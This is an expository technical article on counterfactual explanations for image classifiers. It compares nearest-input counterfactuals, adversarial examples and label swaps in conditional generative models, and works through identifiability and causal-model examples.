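# Counterfactual explanations from conditional generative models

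## Background: classifiers, generative models and counterfactual explanations

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, for example a digit from 0 to 9. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and each decision depends on so many adjustable numbers (the network's weights) that nobody can read the reason for it from them. A counterfactual explanation is a second picture, close to the first, that the classifier puts in a different class. By comparing the two, a person can see what would have had to look different for the decision to change, without having to interpret the weights.

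Conditional generative models, which produce images of a requested class, are a convenient source of counterfactual images. One can encode an image with its own class and decode the result with another, and the output looks like the same picture as a member of the other class. It is much less obvious that this output explains anything about a classifier. In *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) argue that work on image-generating methods has largely become disconnected from older research on what an explanation should be. Readers need some background in both to judge the results.

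### Three things that "class" can mean

A classifier is a function $f$ that maps the pixel values of an image to one of $k$ classes. The network usually computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. Developers set its weights by training it on images that people have already sorted into these classes.

Papers in this literature often use two datasets, MNIST and CelebA. MNIST contains handwritten digits in ten classes. It has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, all grey-scale and 28 by 28 pixels (*Augmenting Variational Autoencoders with Sparse Labels*, 2019). It is an easy test because most modern classifiers solve it almost perfectly, and success on it is little evidence that a method will work on photographs. CelebA contains celebrity faces with attributes such as eyeglasses, a smile or blond hair.

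If someone hurriedly writes a 4 and nearly closes the top, the true class is still 4, because that is what the writer meant. If the person who sorted the images recorded it as a 9, the dataset label is 9. The prediction is whatever the classifier returns, which could be either digit. The three usually agree, so people switch between them without noticing. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports test errors of 1.64% and 1.54% for two small networks trained on MNIST, so each network's prediction differed from the dataset label on roughly 160 of the 10,000 test images. An explanation of a classifier has to concern the prediction. A picture of a 4 turning into a 9 may be correct about the digits without showing how the classifier responds to the change.

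### Generative models and latent codes

A generative model approximates the probability distribution behind a set of images and can produce new images that might have belonged to the set. Many such models use a latent code, a list of numbers that represents the content of one image. A decoder network turns a code into an image, and an encoder network turns an image into a code. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, by Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, surveys the three most common families. A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder trained together. A generative adversarial network trains its decoder against a second network that scores how real the output looks. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image through many small denoising steps.

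A conditional generative model takes a class as an additional input, its label. Handwritten digits show the idea well, and the model that Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014), in *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, built for them has the following parts:

$$y \sim p(y), \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0, I), \qquad x \sim p_\theta(x \mid y, z)$$

Here $y$ is the digit and $z$ is the latent code, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution independently of the digit. The decoder $p_\theta$ produces the image $x$ from both. The encoder $q_\phi(z \mid x, y)$ takes an image and its label and returns a mean and a spread for each number in the code. Training favours codes from which the decoder can rebuild the image and penalises codes that stray from the Gaussian. Since the decoder already receives the digit through $y$, the code doesn't have to include it and can instead describe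 the handwriting, such as the thickness and slant of the strokes.

This separation of label and style is easy to try out. *Semi-supervised Sequential Generative Models* (2020) describes inferring the style from an MNIST image and its label, then holding the style fixed while changing the label and reconstructing the image. A thick, slanted 7 should become a thick, slanted 2. Kingma and colleagues present their own such results as qualitative. The independence of $y$ and $z$ is a modelling assumption. Training encourages the encoder to satisfy this assumption but does not guarantee that $z$ contains no information about the digit.

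The label can come from the dataset or from the classifier. Kingma and colleagues' model uses the dataset label, where one exists. In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) instead group their training images by the class that the classifier predicts. The two models would learn to generate slightly different images for the label "9", because people and the classifier don't label exactly the same images as 9s.

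### The nearest input with another prediction

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the usual definition of a counterfactual explanation, written with automated decisions about people in mind. In its stock example, a bank's system refuses a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 but would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000. In general, the explanation states which values led to the score and which other values would have led to a different one, with everything else constant. An ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible, and so describes what Wachter et al., borrowing a phrase from philosophy, call the "closest possible world" in which the decision is different.

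As an optimisation problem, for an input $x$ and a desired output $y'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term measures how far the model's output $f_w(x')$ is from the desired output $y'$, and $d$ measures how far the new input is from the old. The optimization changes the input while keeping the weights $w$ fixed, which is the reverse of training. In practice, one solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$.

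Everything then depends on $d$. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute change in each feature, divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data (its median absolute deviation). A sum of absolute changes tends to favour solutions that alter a few features and leave the rest alone, which makes them easier for a person to take in. Later work often uses a stricter form, which Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, set beside the original:

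$$\arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual can show some of the features a decision depends on, but can't rule out that it depends on others. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. Some of the counterfactuals for black students changed the student's race, which is evidence that race affected those predictions. The counterfactuals for white students didn't change race, but that isn't evidence that race was irrelevant to their predictions.

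### What happens on raw pixels

Szegedy and colleagues had posed nearly the same problem for images four years earlier, for a different purpose:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $r$ is the change to the pixels, $l$ is the class they wanted the classifier to return, and the last condition keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. For every network and image they tried, they found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. They used the name adversarial examples for images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows a picture of a panda that a network classifies correctly next to an apparently identical picture that it misclassifies.

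The changes are small. On MNIST, an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel cut the accuracy of one of the small networks on its training images from 100% to zero. Random noise is far less effective. Even when it made the digits almost unreadable to people, the predictions were still right about half the time.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give a simple account of why. Consider a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and decides by the total, $w^\top x$. Now shift every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The total moves by

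$$w^\top \eta = \epsilon \, m \, n, \qquad \eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(w)$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ the average size of a weight. No single pixel has moved by more than $\epsilon$, but the effect on the total grows with the number of pixels, and even a tiny MNIST image has 784. The authors tried this on a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6%; with $\epsilon = 0.25$ it rose to 99%. People can still read digits with that much distortion, and the pattern that did the damage has no recognisable connection to the difference between a 3 and a 7. Deep networks are not linear, which is the natural objection, but the same cheap step (with the gradient in place of the weights) made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of the altered test digits.

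So a person who asks what would have to look different for this 3 to be a 7 gets back a 3 with some faint texture on it. This answer is true of the classifier, whose output really does change with that texture, but the person can't learn anything from it.

Wachter and colleagues describe an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name", and note that existing attacks favoured small changes to very many variables. They also suspected that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and concluded that counterfactuals on photographs would not be reliable explanations until someone could characterise that space. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) asks where the explanatory difference comes from if the two procedures are formally the same. One answer, in Freiesleben's *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020),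 is that they differ in their relation to the true label and in how far they may be from the original input. Distinguishing the true class from the prediction helps explain the first difference. An adversarial 3 is still a 3, so the prediction "7" is wrong, whereas a useful counterfactual can be an image that has actually become a 7, which makes that prediction right.

### Requiring the result to be probable

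The other reply is to put the "possible world" into the mathematics. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, add a condition to the constrained problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \quad \text{and} \quad p(x' \mid y') \ge \delta$$

The new image must now be reasonably probable as a member of the target class, and $\delta$ sets how probable. A 3 with faint texture added fails this requirement because it is very improbable as a 7.

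This approach requires a model of the density $p(x' \mid y')$. Artelt and Hammer used mixtures of Gaussians, which suit small tabular datasets but work poorly in many dimensions. Wielopolski and colleagues instead use a conditional normalizing flow, a generative model made of invertible steps that can calculate the exact density it assigns to any input. They set $\delta$ from the median density of the training data, which is a demanding threshold if about half of the real examples fall below it. Their experiments also use tabular data. For images, Sevellec and colleagues adopt Artelt and Hammer's definition but approximate it, because the exact problem requires a sensible distance measure and a difficult optimisation.

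Vaeth and colleagues use a related condition to define the difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. Both must be close to the original and receive the target prediction, but a counterfactual has high probability under the distribution of real images and an adversarial example has low probability. They tested this by adding eyeglasses to CelebA faces, using a diffusion model to compute the probabilities. The adversarial images stayed nearer to the originals (a distance of 0.1 against 0.6) but were less probable, needing 1.1 more bits per dimension to encode than the originals, while the counterfactuals needed 0.4 fewer. I would treat these numbers with some caution because the model that scored the images also generated the counterfactuals, and on the study's synthetic pictures of sports balls the gap almost disappeared (0.4 extra bits against 0.3).

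Their condition is also weaker than Artelt and Hammer's in one respect. It requires the image to be probable overall, so an ordinary 3 that the classifier labels a 7 can satisfy it despite being improbable as a 7.

Artelt and Hammer prove that, under the stronger condition, the requirement $f(x') = y'$ is redundant if the classifier makes no errors, because any image that is probable enough under the target class already receives the target prediction. The nearest plausible counterfactual is then the same for every perfect classifier, and one can compute it from the data alone. They prove the same conclusion under the weaker assumption that the classifier is right about the original input and about the nearest plausible member of each other class. A realistic counterfactual for a good classifier may therefore contain very little information specific to that classifier.

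### Two routes to a counterfactual image

There are two ways to produce a counterfactual with a generative model. One is to search for an input that changes the prediction, using the generative model to keep the search among realistic images. Kirilenko and colleagues describe the common version, which uses the classifier at every step to adjust the latent code until the decoded image is assigned to the target class, with a penalty for moving away from the original. The other way is to change the label given to a conditional generative model and decode, which needs no search and need not involve the classifier. The resulting image reflects what the generative model has learned about the two classes, and one has to run the classifier on it to find out whether the prediction changed. Many methods combine elements of both. LeapFactual, which Sevellec and colleagues discuss, encodes under the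 input's class and decodes under the target class, but repeats this several times and queries the classifier each time. CounterFlow uses the classifier during training and needs only the source and target labels when it produces an image.

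## Encoding an image under one label and decoding it under another

The label swap was first used to inspect a generative model rather than explain a classifier. Kingma and colleagues encoded some test images and decoded each latent code under every label to show that their model had separated the digit from the handwriting. Each row of their figure starts with a real digit, followed by generated digits in the same handwriting. They called the generated images "analogical fantasies" and made similar ones from photographs of house numbers. In a version of the model with only two numbers in the latent code, one side of the range gave upright writing and the other gave slanted writing for all three digits shown.

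*From A to Z* (2016), which applies the idea to letters, calls these results compelling but points out that Kingma and colleagues did not train their model directly to preserve style. It also notes that nobody could produce a "B" from a single "A" without some prior knowledge. In a label swap, that knowledge comes from the generative model's training, so the new image depends on that training as well as on the original image.

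### The operation and its two conditions

Suppose a generator computes an image $x$ from a latent code $u$ and a label $y$, and that under any one label each image has exactly one code. Swapping the label from $y$ to $y'$ then takes two steps:

$$u = g^{-1}(x, y), \qquad x' = g(u, y')$$

These equations do not depend on any particular architecture. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) covers versions with normalizing flows, variational autoencoders and adversarial networks, and *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) uses a diffusion model. The same approach also applies to data other than images. *scCBGM* (2026) encodes measurements of a single cell, edits some named biological concepts, keeps the remaining "unknown factors" and decodes the result.

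Much of this work uses the vocabulary of Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which every variable is a function of its causes and a noise term representing everything unrecorded. Pearl computes a counterfactual by inferring the noise from what happened (abduction), changing one of the causes (action) and recalculating the outcome (prediction). Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) built image models around these steps in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*. As Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, a counterfactual differs from ordinary generation because it keeps the original noise. For example, decoding the code inferred from a particular 4 under the label 9 gives the 9 that its writer might have written, whereas decoding a fresh code under that label gives an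 arbitrary 9.

Pearl's counterfactuals differ somewhat from those defined by Wachter and colleagues, because Pearl's steps include no classifier and don't require the change to be small. The steps also assume that the label helped to produce the image, which is reasonable for a digit that someone decided to write, but not for a classifier's prediction, which comes after the image.

The label swap needs two conditions:

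1. Decoding under the original label returns the original image, so $g(u, y) = x$.
2. The code carries no information about the label, so $p(u \mid y)$ is the same for every $y$.

An exactly invertible generator recovers the original image when it encodes and decodes it under the same label. A separately trained encoder allows only approximate recovery. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, call this property composition and measure it by the distance between an image and its reconstruction. They can also repeat the encoding and decoding several times, which makes small corruptions easier to see.

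The second condition makes the result a plausible member of the target class. If the codes of classes A and B have the same distribution, decoding A's codes under B produces images with the distribution of class B, provided the generator has learned that class correctly. If the two distributions differ, the decoder receives combinations of code and label that were rare or absent in training, and its output for them could be almost anything.

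### A worked example

Let each image be a single number, such as its average brightness. In class A the numbers are normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and in class B they are normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. A suitable generator is

$$g(u, A) = 2 + u, \qquad g(u, B) = 10 + 2u, \qquad u \sim \mathcal N(0, 1)$$

The code $u$ is the number of standard deviations an image lies above its class average. For the input 3, encoding under A gives $u = (3-2)/1 = 1$, and decoding under B gives $x' = 10 + 2 \times 1 = 12$. Both 3 and 12 are larger than about 84% of their class, so the swap keeps the input's relative position. Pawlowski and colleagues apply the same kind of formula to every pixel, using a neural network to compute the means and standard deviations.

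Suppose the encoder is slightly wrong and returns 0.8 for the input 3. Decoding gives 2.8 under A and 11.6 under B. Someone who compares 11.6 with the original 3 will attribute the whole difference to the class, although the encoder caused part of it. In images, this error usually appears as blur, which a viewer could mistake for a feature of the target class. The reconstruction error can also be smaller than the error in the swapped value. Here the reconstruction is off by 0.2 and the swapped value by 0.4, because class B is twice as spread out as class A.

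Pawlowski and colleagues reduce the blur by adding to the original image only the change that the new label makes to the decoder's average output $\mu$. When the pixel noise has a constant spread, this is

$$x' = x + \bigl[\mu(u, y') - \mu(u, y)\bigr]$$

The formula preserves fine detail. It also returns the original exactly whenever $y' = y$, even if the decoder is very poor, so passing the composition test is no longer evidence of a good decoder. The formula also copies anything the decoder failed to reproduce into the new image. If the reconstruction of a 3 lacks the tip of a stroke, that tip will reappear on the counterfactual 7.

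Failures of the second condition are harder to notice. All four generators in this table reproduce both classes perfectly and reconstruct every input, but only the first generator's codes carry no information about the label.

| Decoding under A | Decoding under B | Codes of A: mean, s.d. | Codes of B: mean, s.d. | The input 3 becomes | All of class A becomes: mean, s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
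| $2+u$ | $10+2u$ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 12 | 10, 2 |
| $2+u$ | $10+u$ | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 11 | 10, 1 |
| $2+u$ | $6+u$ | 0, 1 | 4, 2 | 7 | 6, 1 |
| $u$ | $u$ | 2, 1 | 10, 2 | 3 | 2, 1 |

With $10+u$, the average code is 0 in both classes, so comparing averages would not reveal the problem. But a code of 5 almost certainly comes from B, and the swapped images are too similar to one another. With $6+u$, the input 3 becomes an unusually low member of B, because half the difference between the class averages stayed in the code. With $u$, the code is the image itself, so the new label has no effect.

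That last generator still produces perfect samples of B if one draws the codes from those of B. So a model can pass an ordinary sampling test and still fail at label swaps. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) report this behaviour in real image models in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*. They also tested the earlier model of Pawlowski and colleagues on a version of MNIST, using a digit classifier with about 99.5% accuracy to read the results. When they changed only the thickness or brightness of the strokes, the classifier found the right digit about 99% of the time. When they changed the digit, it found the new one in 83.18% of the images. A heavier training penalty on the code raised this to 97.89%, as one would expect if the code had contained some of the old digit. But leakage may not fully explain the errors, since random codes did no better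 than encoded ones under the lighter penalty (about 82%).

Even when both conditions hold, the data do not determine which member of B corresponds to the input 3, because other pairings of the two classes can also satisfy those conditions.

### The nearest counterfactual to the same input

So far the example has had no classifier. If A and B are equally common, the best possible classifier picks whichever class has the higher density, and its boundary lies where the two densities are equal:

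$$e^{-(x-2)^2/2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-(x-10)^2/8} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 3x^2 + 4x - 84 - 8\ln 2 = 0$$

The solutions are about 4.84 and −6.17. The classifier assigns everything between them to A and everything else to B. (Numbers below −6.17 go to B only because B has the wider tails; in practice neither class has members there.)

For the input 3, the nearest counterfactual is just above 4.84, a change of about 1.84, while the label swap gives 12, a change of 9. The classifier assigns both to B, but the nearest counterfactual is unusual in either class, since only about one B in 200 is as low as 4.84 and fewer than one A in 400 is as high. The value 12 is typical of B and easy to distinguish from an A.

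Changing the classifier also affects the two answers differently. If a developer moved the boundary from 4.84 to 6, the nearest counterfactual would move to just above 6, but the label swap would still give 12.

A label swap doesn't always change the prediction. The input −1 has the code −3 and becomes 4, which the classifier still assigns to A. Under the two conditions, the swapped members of A have the same distribution as real members of B, so the flip rate over all of A equals the classifier's accuracy on B, here about 99.5%. Any accurate classifier paired with a good generator would therefore produce a high flip rate, whichever features the classifier relies on.

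One difficulty with finding the nearest counterfactual is deciding how to measure distance. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that different features rarely have comparable scales. In the law-school experiment in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, the choice of distance greatly changed the result for a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an entrance-exam score of 18.3. With an unweighted squared distance, the nearest counterfactual that gave an average prediction had a grade average of 8.4, far outside the range of real grades, and an exam score of 20.6. With Wachter and colleagues' weighted distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

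There may also be more than one nearest point. In the worked example, an input of about −0.67 is equally far from both boundaries. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) follows the philosophical tradition in which a counterfactual statement is true only if it holds in all the closest worlds, so its explanations list every closest change, joined by "or". It contrasts these with explanations that need only one example of a changed prediction. A label swap that changes the classifier's prediction is one such example, but it does not show whether a smaller change would have been enough.

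### What each answer is good for

The nearest counterfactual suits someone who wants to know where the decision changes, such as an applicant just below a bank's threshold or a developer checking that threshold. The label swap suits someone who needs to see what the other class looks like. It produces a member of that class about as typical as the original was of its own, so in the example an extreme A such as 5 becomes 16, an equally extreme B. Choosing the most typical B instead would give 10 for every input.

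Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, compared small changes with realistic ones in an online game. Players fed imaginary aliens with combinations of five plants and tried to make the pack grow. After every second round, the game showed one group the closest combination that would have worked better, and showed the other group a better combination from the model's training data. Among the 74 players whose data the researchers kept, the group shown the closest combinations ended with larger packs, with significant differences in the last two of the 12 rounds. The researchers had expected the realistic combinations to help more. The groups rated the explanations about equally useful, and neither was clearly better at naming the plants that mattered.

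In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) showed 42 people MNIST digits that a network had misread, and asked them to draw or erase until the network would read the digit correctly. People made larger edits than a method that moves the image just over the decision boundary, and their edits brought it closer to a typical example of the intended digit.

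These findings are compatible because the tasks were different. Kuhl and colleagues' players had no idea what a normal alien diet was, so a realistic example had no advantage for them, and a small correction to their last attempt was easy to use. The participants in Delaney and colleagues' study already knew what a 5 looks like. They were also correcting a real 5 that the network had misread as a 3, which is easier to imagine than turning a real 3 into a 5. Neither study tested label swaps, so neither provides evidence that people learn more from them than from a nearest counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, and suggest offering several different counterfactuals.

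### When one image has many counterfactuals

Many encoders return a distribution over codes. For the input 3, an encoder might return a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25. Decoding under B then gives a distribution with mean 12 and standard deviation 0.5, so most of the counterfactuals fall between 11 and 13. For real images, the distribution of counterfactuals usually has no simple formula, so Pawlowski and colleagues sample. They draw a code from the encoder's distribution, compute the pixel noise that would make this code reproduce the original exactly, decode the code and noise under the new label, and repeat.

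Sometimes the ambiguity is real. Nobody can tell from a plain vertical 1 how wide its writer would make the loops of an 8, so a good model should offer narrow and wide ones. In other cases the spread only reflects an imprecise encoder. In the worked example, the number 3 determines its code exactly, so a perfect encoder would return 1 every time. Monteiro and colleagues note that in most real applications it is hard to determine whether the true process is invertible, so one often can't tell these two cases apart.

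Sampling also makes validity a matter of probability. The input −0.9 has an average code of −2.9, which decodes to 4.2 under B. With the same spread as before, about one counterfactual in ten lands above 4.84 and changes the classifier's decision. A person who sees a single draw can't know this. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues display the uncertainty next to their counterfactual brain scans and chest X-rays, so that viewers can see which parts of the change vary between draws.

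## What keeping the other features can mean

In the worked example, the generator was $2+u$ for class A and $10+2u$ for class B, and the label swap turned the input 3 into 12. If we replace the formula for B with $10-2u$, the generator still produces exactly the same class B, because $u$ and $-u$ have the same distribution. It also reconstructs every input, and its codes carry no information about the label. But the label swap now turns the input 3, whose code is 1, into 8. A relatively bright A therefore becomes a relatively dim B instead of a relatively bright one. Nothing in a dataset of separate As and Bs favours 12 over 8.

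In *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) use a similar pair of formulas to warn against trusting a model's counterfactuals just because the model fits the data. Their warning applies even with unlimited data, perfect training and full knowledge of which variables cause which.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that when the code is a single number, the counterfactual is unique if a larger code always gives a larger value, whatever the label. This assumption excludes $10-2u$. When the code has two or more numbers, "larger" no longer has an obvious meaning.

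### Rotating the latent code

Suppose the code for a handwritten digit consists of its thickness $u_1$ and its slant $u_2$, which are independent standard normal numbers. A code of $(0,0)$ means an upright digit of average thickness. The generator $g$ draws the digit with the given thickness and slant under either label. A second generator $g'$ does the same for class A, but rotates the code by 90 degrees before drawing a B:

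$$g'(u, A) = g(u, A), \qquad g'(u, B) = g(R(u), B), \qquad R(u_1, u_2) = (-u_2, u_1)$$

Encoding a digit of class A and decoding it under B gives these results:

| Original digit of class A | Code | Class B under $g$ | Class B under $g'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick, upright | (2, 0) | Thick, upright | Average thickness, strong slant to the right |
| Thin, upright | (−2, 0) | Thin, upright | Average thickness, strong slant to the left |
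| Average thickness, strong slant to the right | (0, 2) | Average thickness, strong slant to the right | Thin, upright |

Both generators fit both classes perfectly. The density of the codes is

$$p(u) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(u_1^2 + u_2^2)/2}$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation doesn't change that distance. So $g'$ draws thick, thin, upright and slanted Bs in exactly the same proportions as $g$. Both generators also meet the two conditions for a label swap, and they would get the same composition, effectiveness and reversibility scores, which are the usual tests of a counterfactual image. Any classifier would have the same flip rate on both.

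Rotating the codes by any angle, not just 90 degrees, gives another generator that fits the data equally well. For example, a rotation by 30 degrees turns the code (2, 0) into about (1.73, 1.00), which gives a fairly thick digit with some slant. This example follows a general argument by Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, who point out that the codes don't have to be Gaussian, because one can convert codes with another distribution into Gaussian ones, rotate them and convert them back.

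An experiment wouldn't distinguish $g$ from $g'$. If a researcher asked people to write randomly chosen digits, both would predict the same collection of images for each digit. They differ only in what they predict a particular writer's A would have looked like as a B.

Anyone who looked at the output of $g'$ would reject it, because people know that handwriting keeps its slant from one digit to the next. This knowledge doesn't come from the two sets of images. A network may have a similar bias built in, since a decoder that shares most of its weights across labels may more easily learn to treat slant the same way for each label.

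An artificial problem with known answers provides some evidence on this. The code is the two axis lengths of an ellipse, the label is an angle, and the output is the point on the ellipse at that angle. Given one point, the model has to find all the others. When the angles were independent of the axis lengths, a normalizing flow built by Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, had an average error of 607%. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, got an error of about 2% with a different kind of flow, although no theorem guaranteed that it would find the right answer. So the choice of network can matter a great deal, and for photographs there are usually no known answers that would reveal a bad choice.

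### How this differs from disentanglement

A code is disentangled if each of its numbers describes one factor, such as thickness or slant. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that a method trained only on images can't guarantee a disentangled code. For any two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to mix every factor into every number without changing the overall distribution of the codes, so something besides the images has to favour the disentangled version.

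They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. On average, the choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. The objective and the strength of the training penalty together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to identify good training runs without knowing the true factors.

Label swaps need less than disentanglement. Suppose a generator rotates the code by the same angle under both labels. Its two numbers no longer correspond to thickness and slant, so the code is entangled. But encoding undoes the rotation that decoding then applies, and a thick upright A still becomes a thick upright B. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove the general rule for generators in which codes and images correspond one to one under each label. Two such generators give the same counterfactuals exactly when

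$$g_1^{-1}(x, y) = h\bigl(g_2^{-1}(x, y)\bigr)$$

for an invertible function $h$ that is the same for every label. The numbers in a code can therefore mean anything, provided they mean the same thing under every label. The generator $g'$ breaks this rule because it rotates only the Bs.

### What makes the answer unique, and what it costs

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove uniqueness in three settings. Only one covers outcomes with many dimensions, such as images, and it requires a third recorded variable $z$ that strongly affects the code and explains any connection between the code and the label.

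For example, suppose the dataset records which school each writer attended, and pupils of one school tend to write thick, upright digits. Their As have codes around (2, 0). Their Bs also have codes around (2, 0) under $g$, but around (0, −2) under $g'$, so under $g'$ the code depends on the label among pupils of the same school. If we assume that a school affects the writing of both digits in the same way, we can rule out $g'$.

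For a code with $d$ numbers, the theorem requires $d+1$ values of $z$ with sufficiently different effects on the code, so three schools could be enough for a code made up of thickness and slant. But the theorem also requires the code to have as many numbers as the image, so a 28 by 28 image would need 785 suitable values. On the ellipse problem, where two numbers are enough, a model that used $z$ correctly had an error of 1%. Two ordinary conditional models, one of which received $z$ as an extra input, had errors above 6,500%.

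De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues don't need a third variable because they assume more about the generator. For each label, it must turn the distribution of codes into the distribution of images while moving points as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. This is an optimal transport problem, and under fairly general conditions it has exactly one solution once the distribution of the codes is fixed. In the handwriting example, if we measure codes and styles on the same scale, $g$ moves nothing and the rotation in $g'$ moves points by an average squared distance of 4, so the assumption selects $g$. On the ellipse problem, the assumption brought the error below 1%.

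The method's counterfactuals are correct only if the real process also minimises squared distance, and there is no general reason why handwriting or disease should do so. The method is also hard to scale, because training has to compare batches of images that share the same values of all the labelled variables. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe scaling to large problems as an open challenge.

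They also state that the resulting map from one class to another preserves order, in a sense that extends "larger codes give larger values" to many dimensions. This does not hold in general. Suppose encoding under A and decoding under B multiply by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each matrix is a permitted stretch. But two As that differ by (−0.5, 1) become Bs that differ by (4, 0.055), so the A with the smaller first value becomes the B with the larger first value. The answer is unique, but it can still reverse how two examples rank on a feature.

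Paired images are the most direct solution. If the same person writes an A and a B with the same pen, the pair shows that a thick A corresponds to a thick B. One exact pair would rule out every rotation in the example, although more general distortions would require many pairs. Locatello and colleagues also suggest using information about which images belong together. Paired images are expensive to collect and never exact, because the writer's hand moves slightly differently each time. For many questions they can't exist, since nobody can scan the same person at the same moment with and without a disease.

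If none of these options is available, one can still estimate how much the answer could vary. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman train one model normally, then train a second to fit the data equally well while its counterfactuals differ as much as possible from the first model's. In a problem with a unique answer, the second model's fit got worse as soon as its counterfactuals began to differ. In a problem with a two-number code and no unique answer, they could differ by about as much as the intervention changed the outcome before the fit got worse. A good fit may therefore be almost no evidence that a model's counterfactual for an individual case is correct. The test can miss alternatives that training fails to find, and these experiments used outcomes of only one or two numbers, far fewer than an image has.

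### Features that should change with the label

So far, "the other features" has meant everything in the code. But some visible features ought to change with the label because the label causes them. A structural causal model, the set of formulas that links each variable to its causes and its noise in Pearl's theory, makes this explicit. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives a causal graph. Pawlowski and colleagues learned such formulas with neural networks and tested them on MNIST digits that they had altered so that thicker strokes were brighter. For thickness $t$, the brightness was

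$$i = 191\,\sigma(0.5\,\epsilon + 2t - 5) + 64$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Take a digit with thickness 2 and brightness 136, and ask how it would look with thickness 4. Pearl's three steps, applied to this digit, are:

1. Infer the noise. Solving the formula for $\epsilon$ gives about 1, so the digit is somewhat bright for its thickness.
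2. Change the cause, by setting $t = 4$.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it. With $\epsilon = 1$, the brightness rises to about 249, and the model redraws the digit with the new thickness and brightness.

"Keeping the brightness" could mean keeping it at 136 or keeping the digit somewhat bright for its thickness. The causal reading is the second, because it keeps the noise fixed. For the image itself, the noise is the latent code, which each family of generative models infers in its own way (diffusion models use inversion).

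Pawlowski and colleagues made the dataset, so they could check the results. They increased the thickness of test digits by 2 and measured the average pixel error. The full model's error was 17.6. A model without the arrow from thickness to brightness had an error of 31.8, because it made the strokes thicker but didn't change their brightness. A third model, in which the image depended on neither variable, had an error of 41.6. All three models learned from the same images, so the differences in error came from the assumed graph.

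### Disease in a scan

Features that share a cause with the label need different treatment. Consider this graph for a brain scan, where ventricles are the fluid-filled cavities in the brain:

$$\text{lesion} \;\leftarrow\; \text{disease} \;\leftarrow\; \text{age} \;\rightarrow\; \text{ventricle size}$$

Patients have larger ventricles than healthy people only because they are older. Setting the disease directly, which Komanduri and colleagues call a hard intervention, removes the causal arrow leading into it. The lesion should therefore appear while age and ventricle size stay the same.

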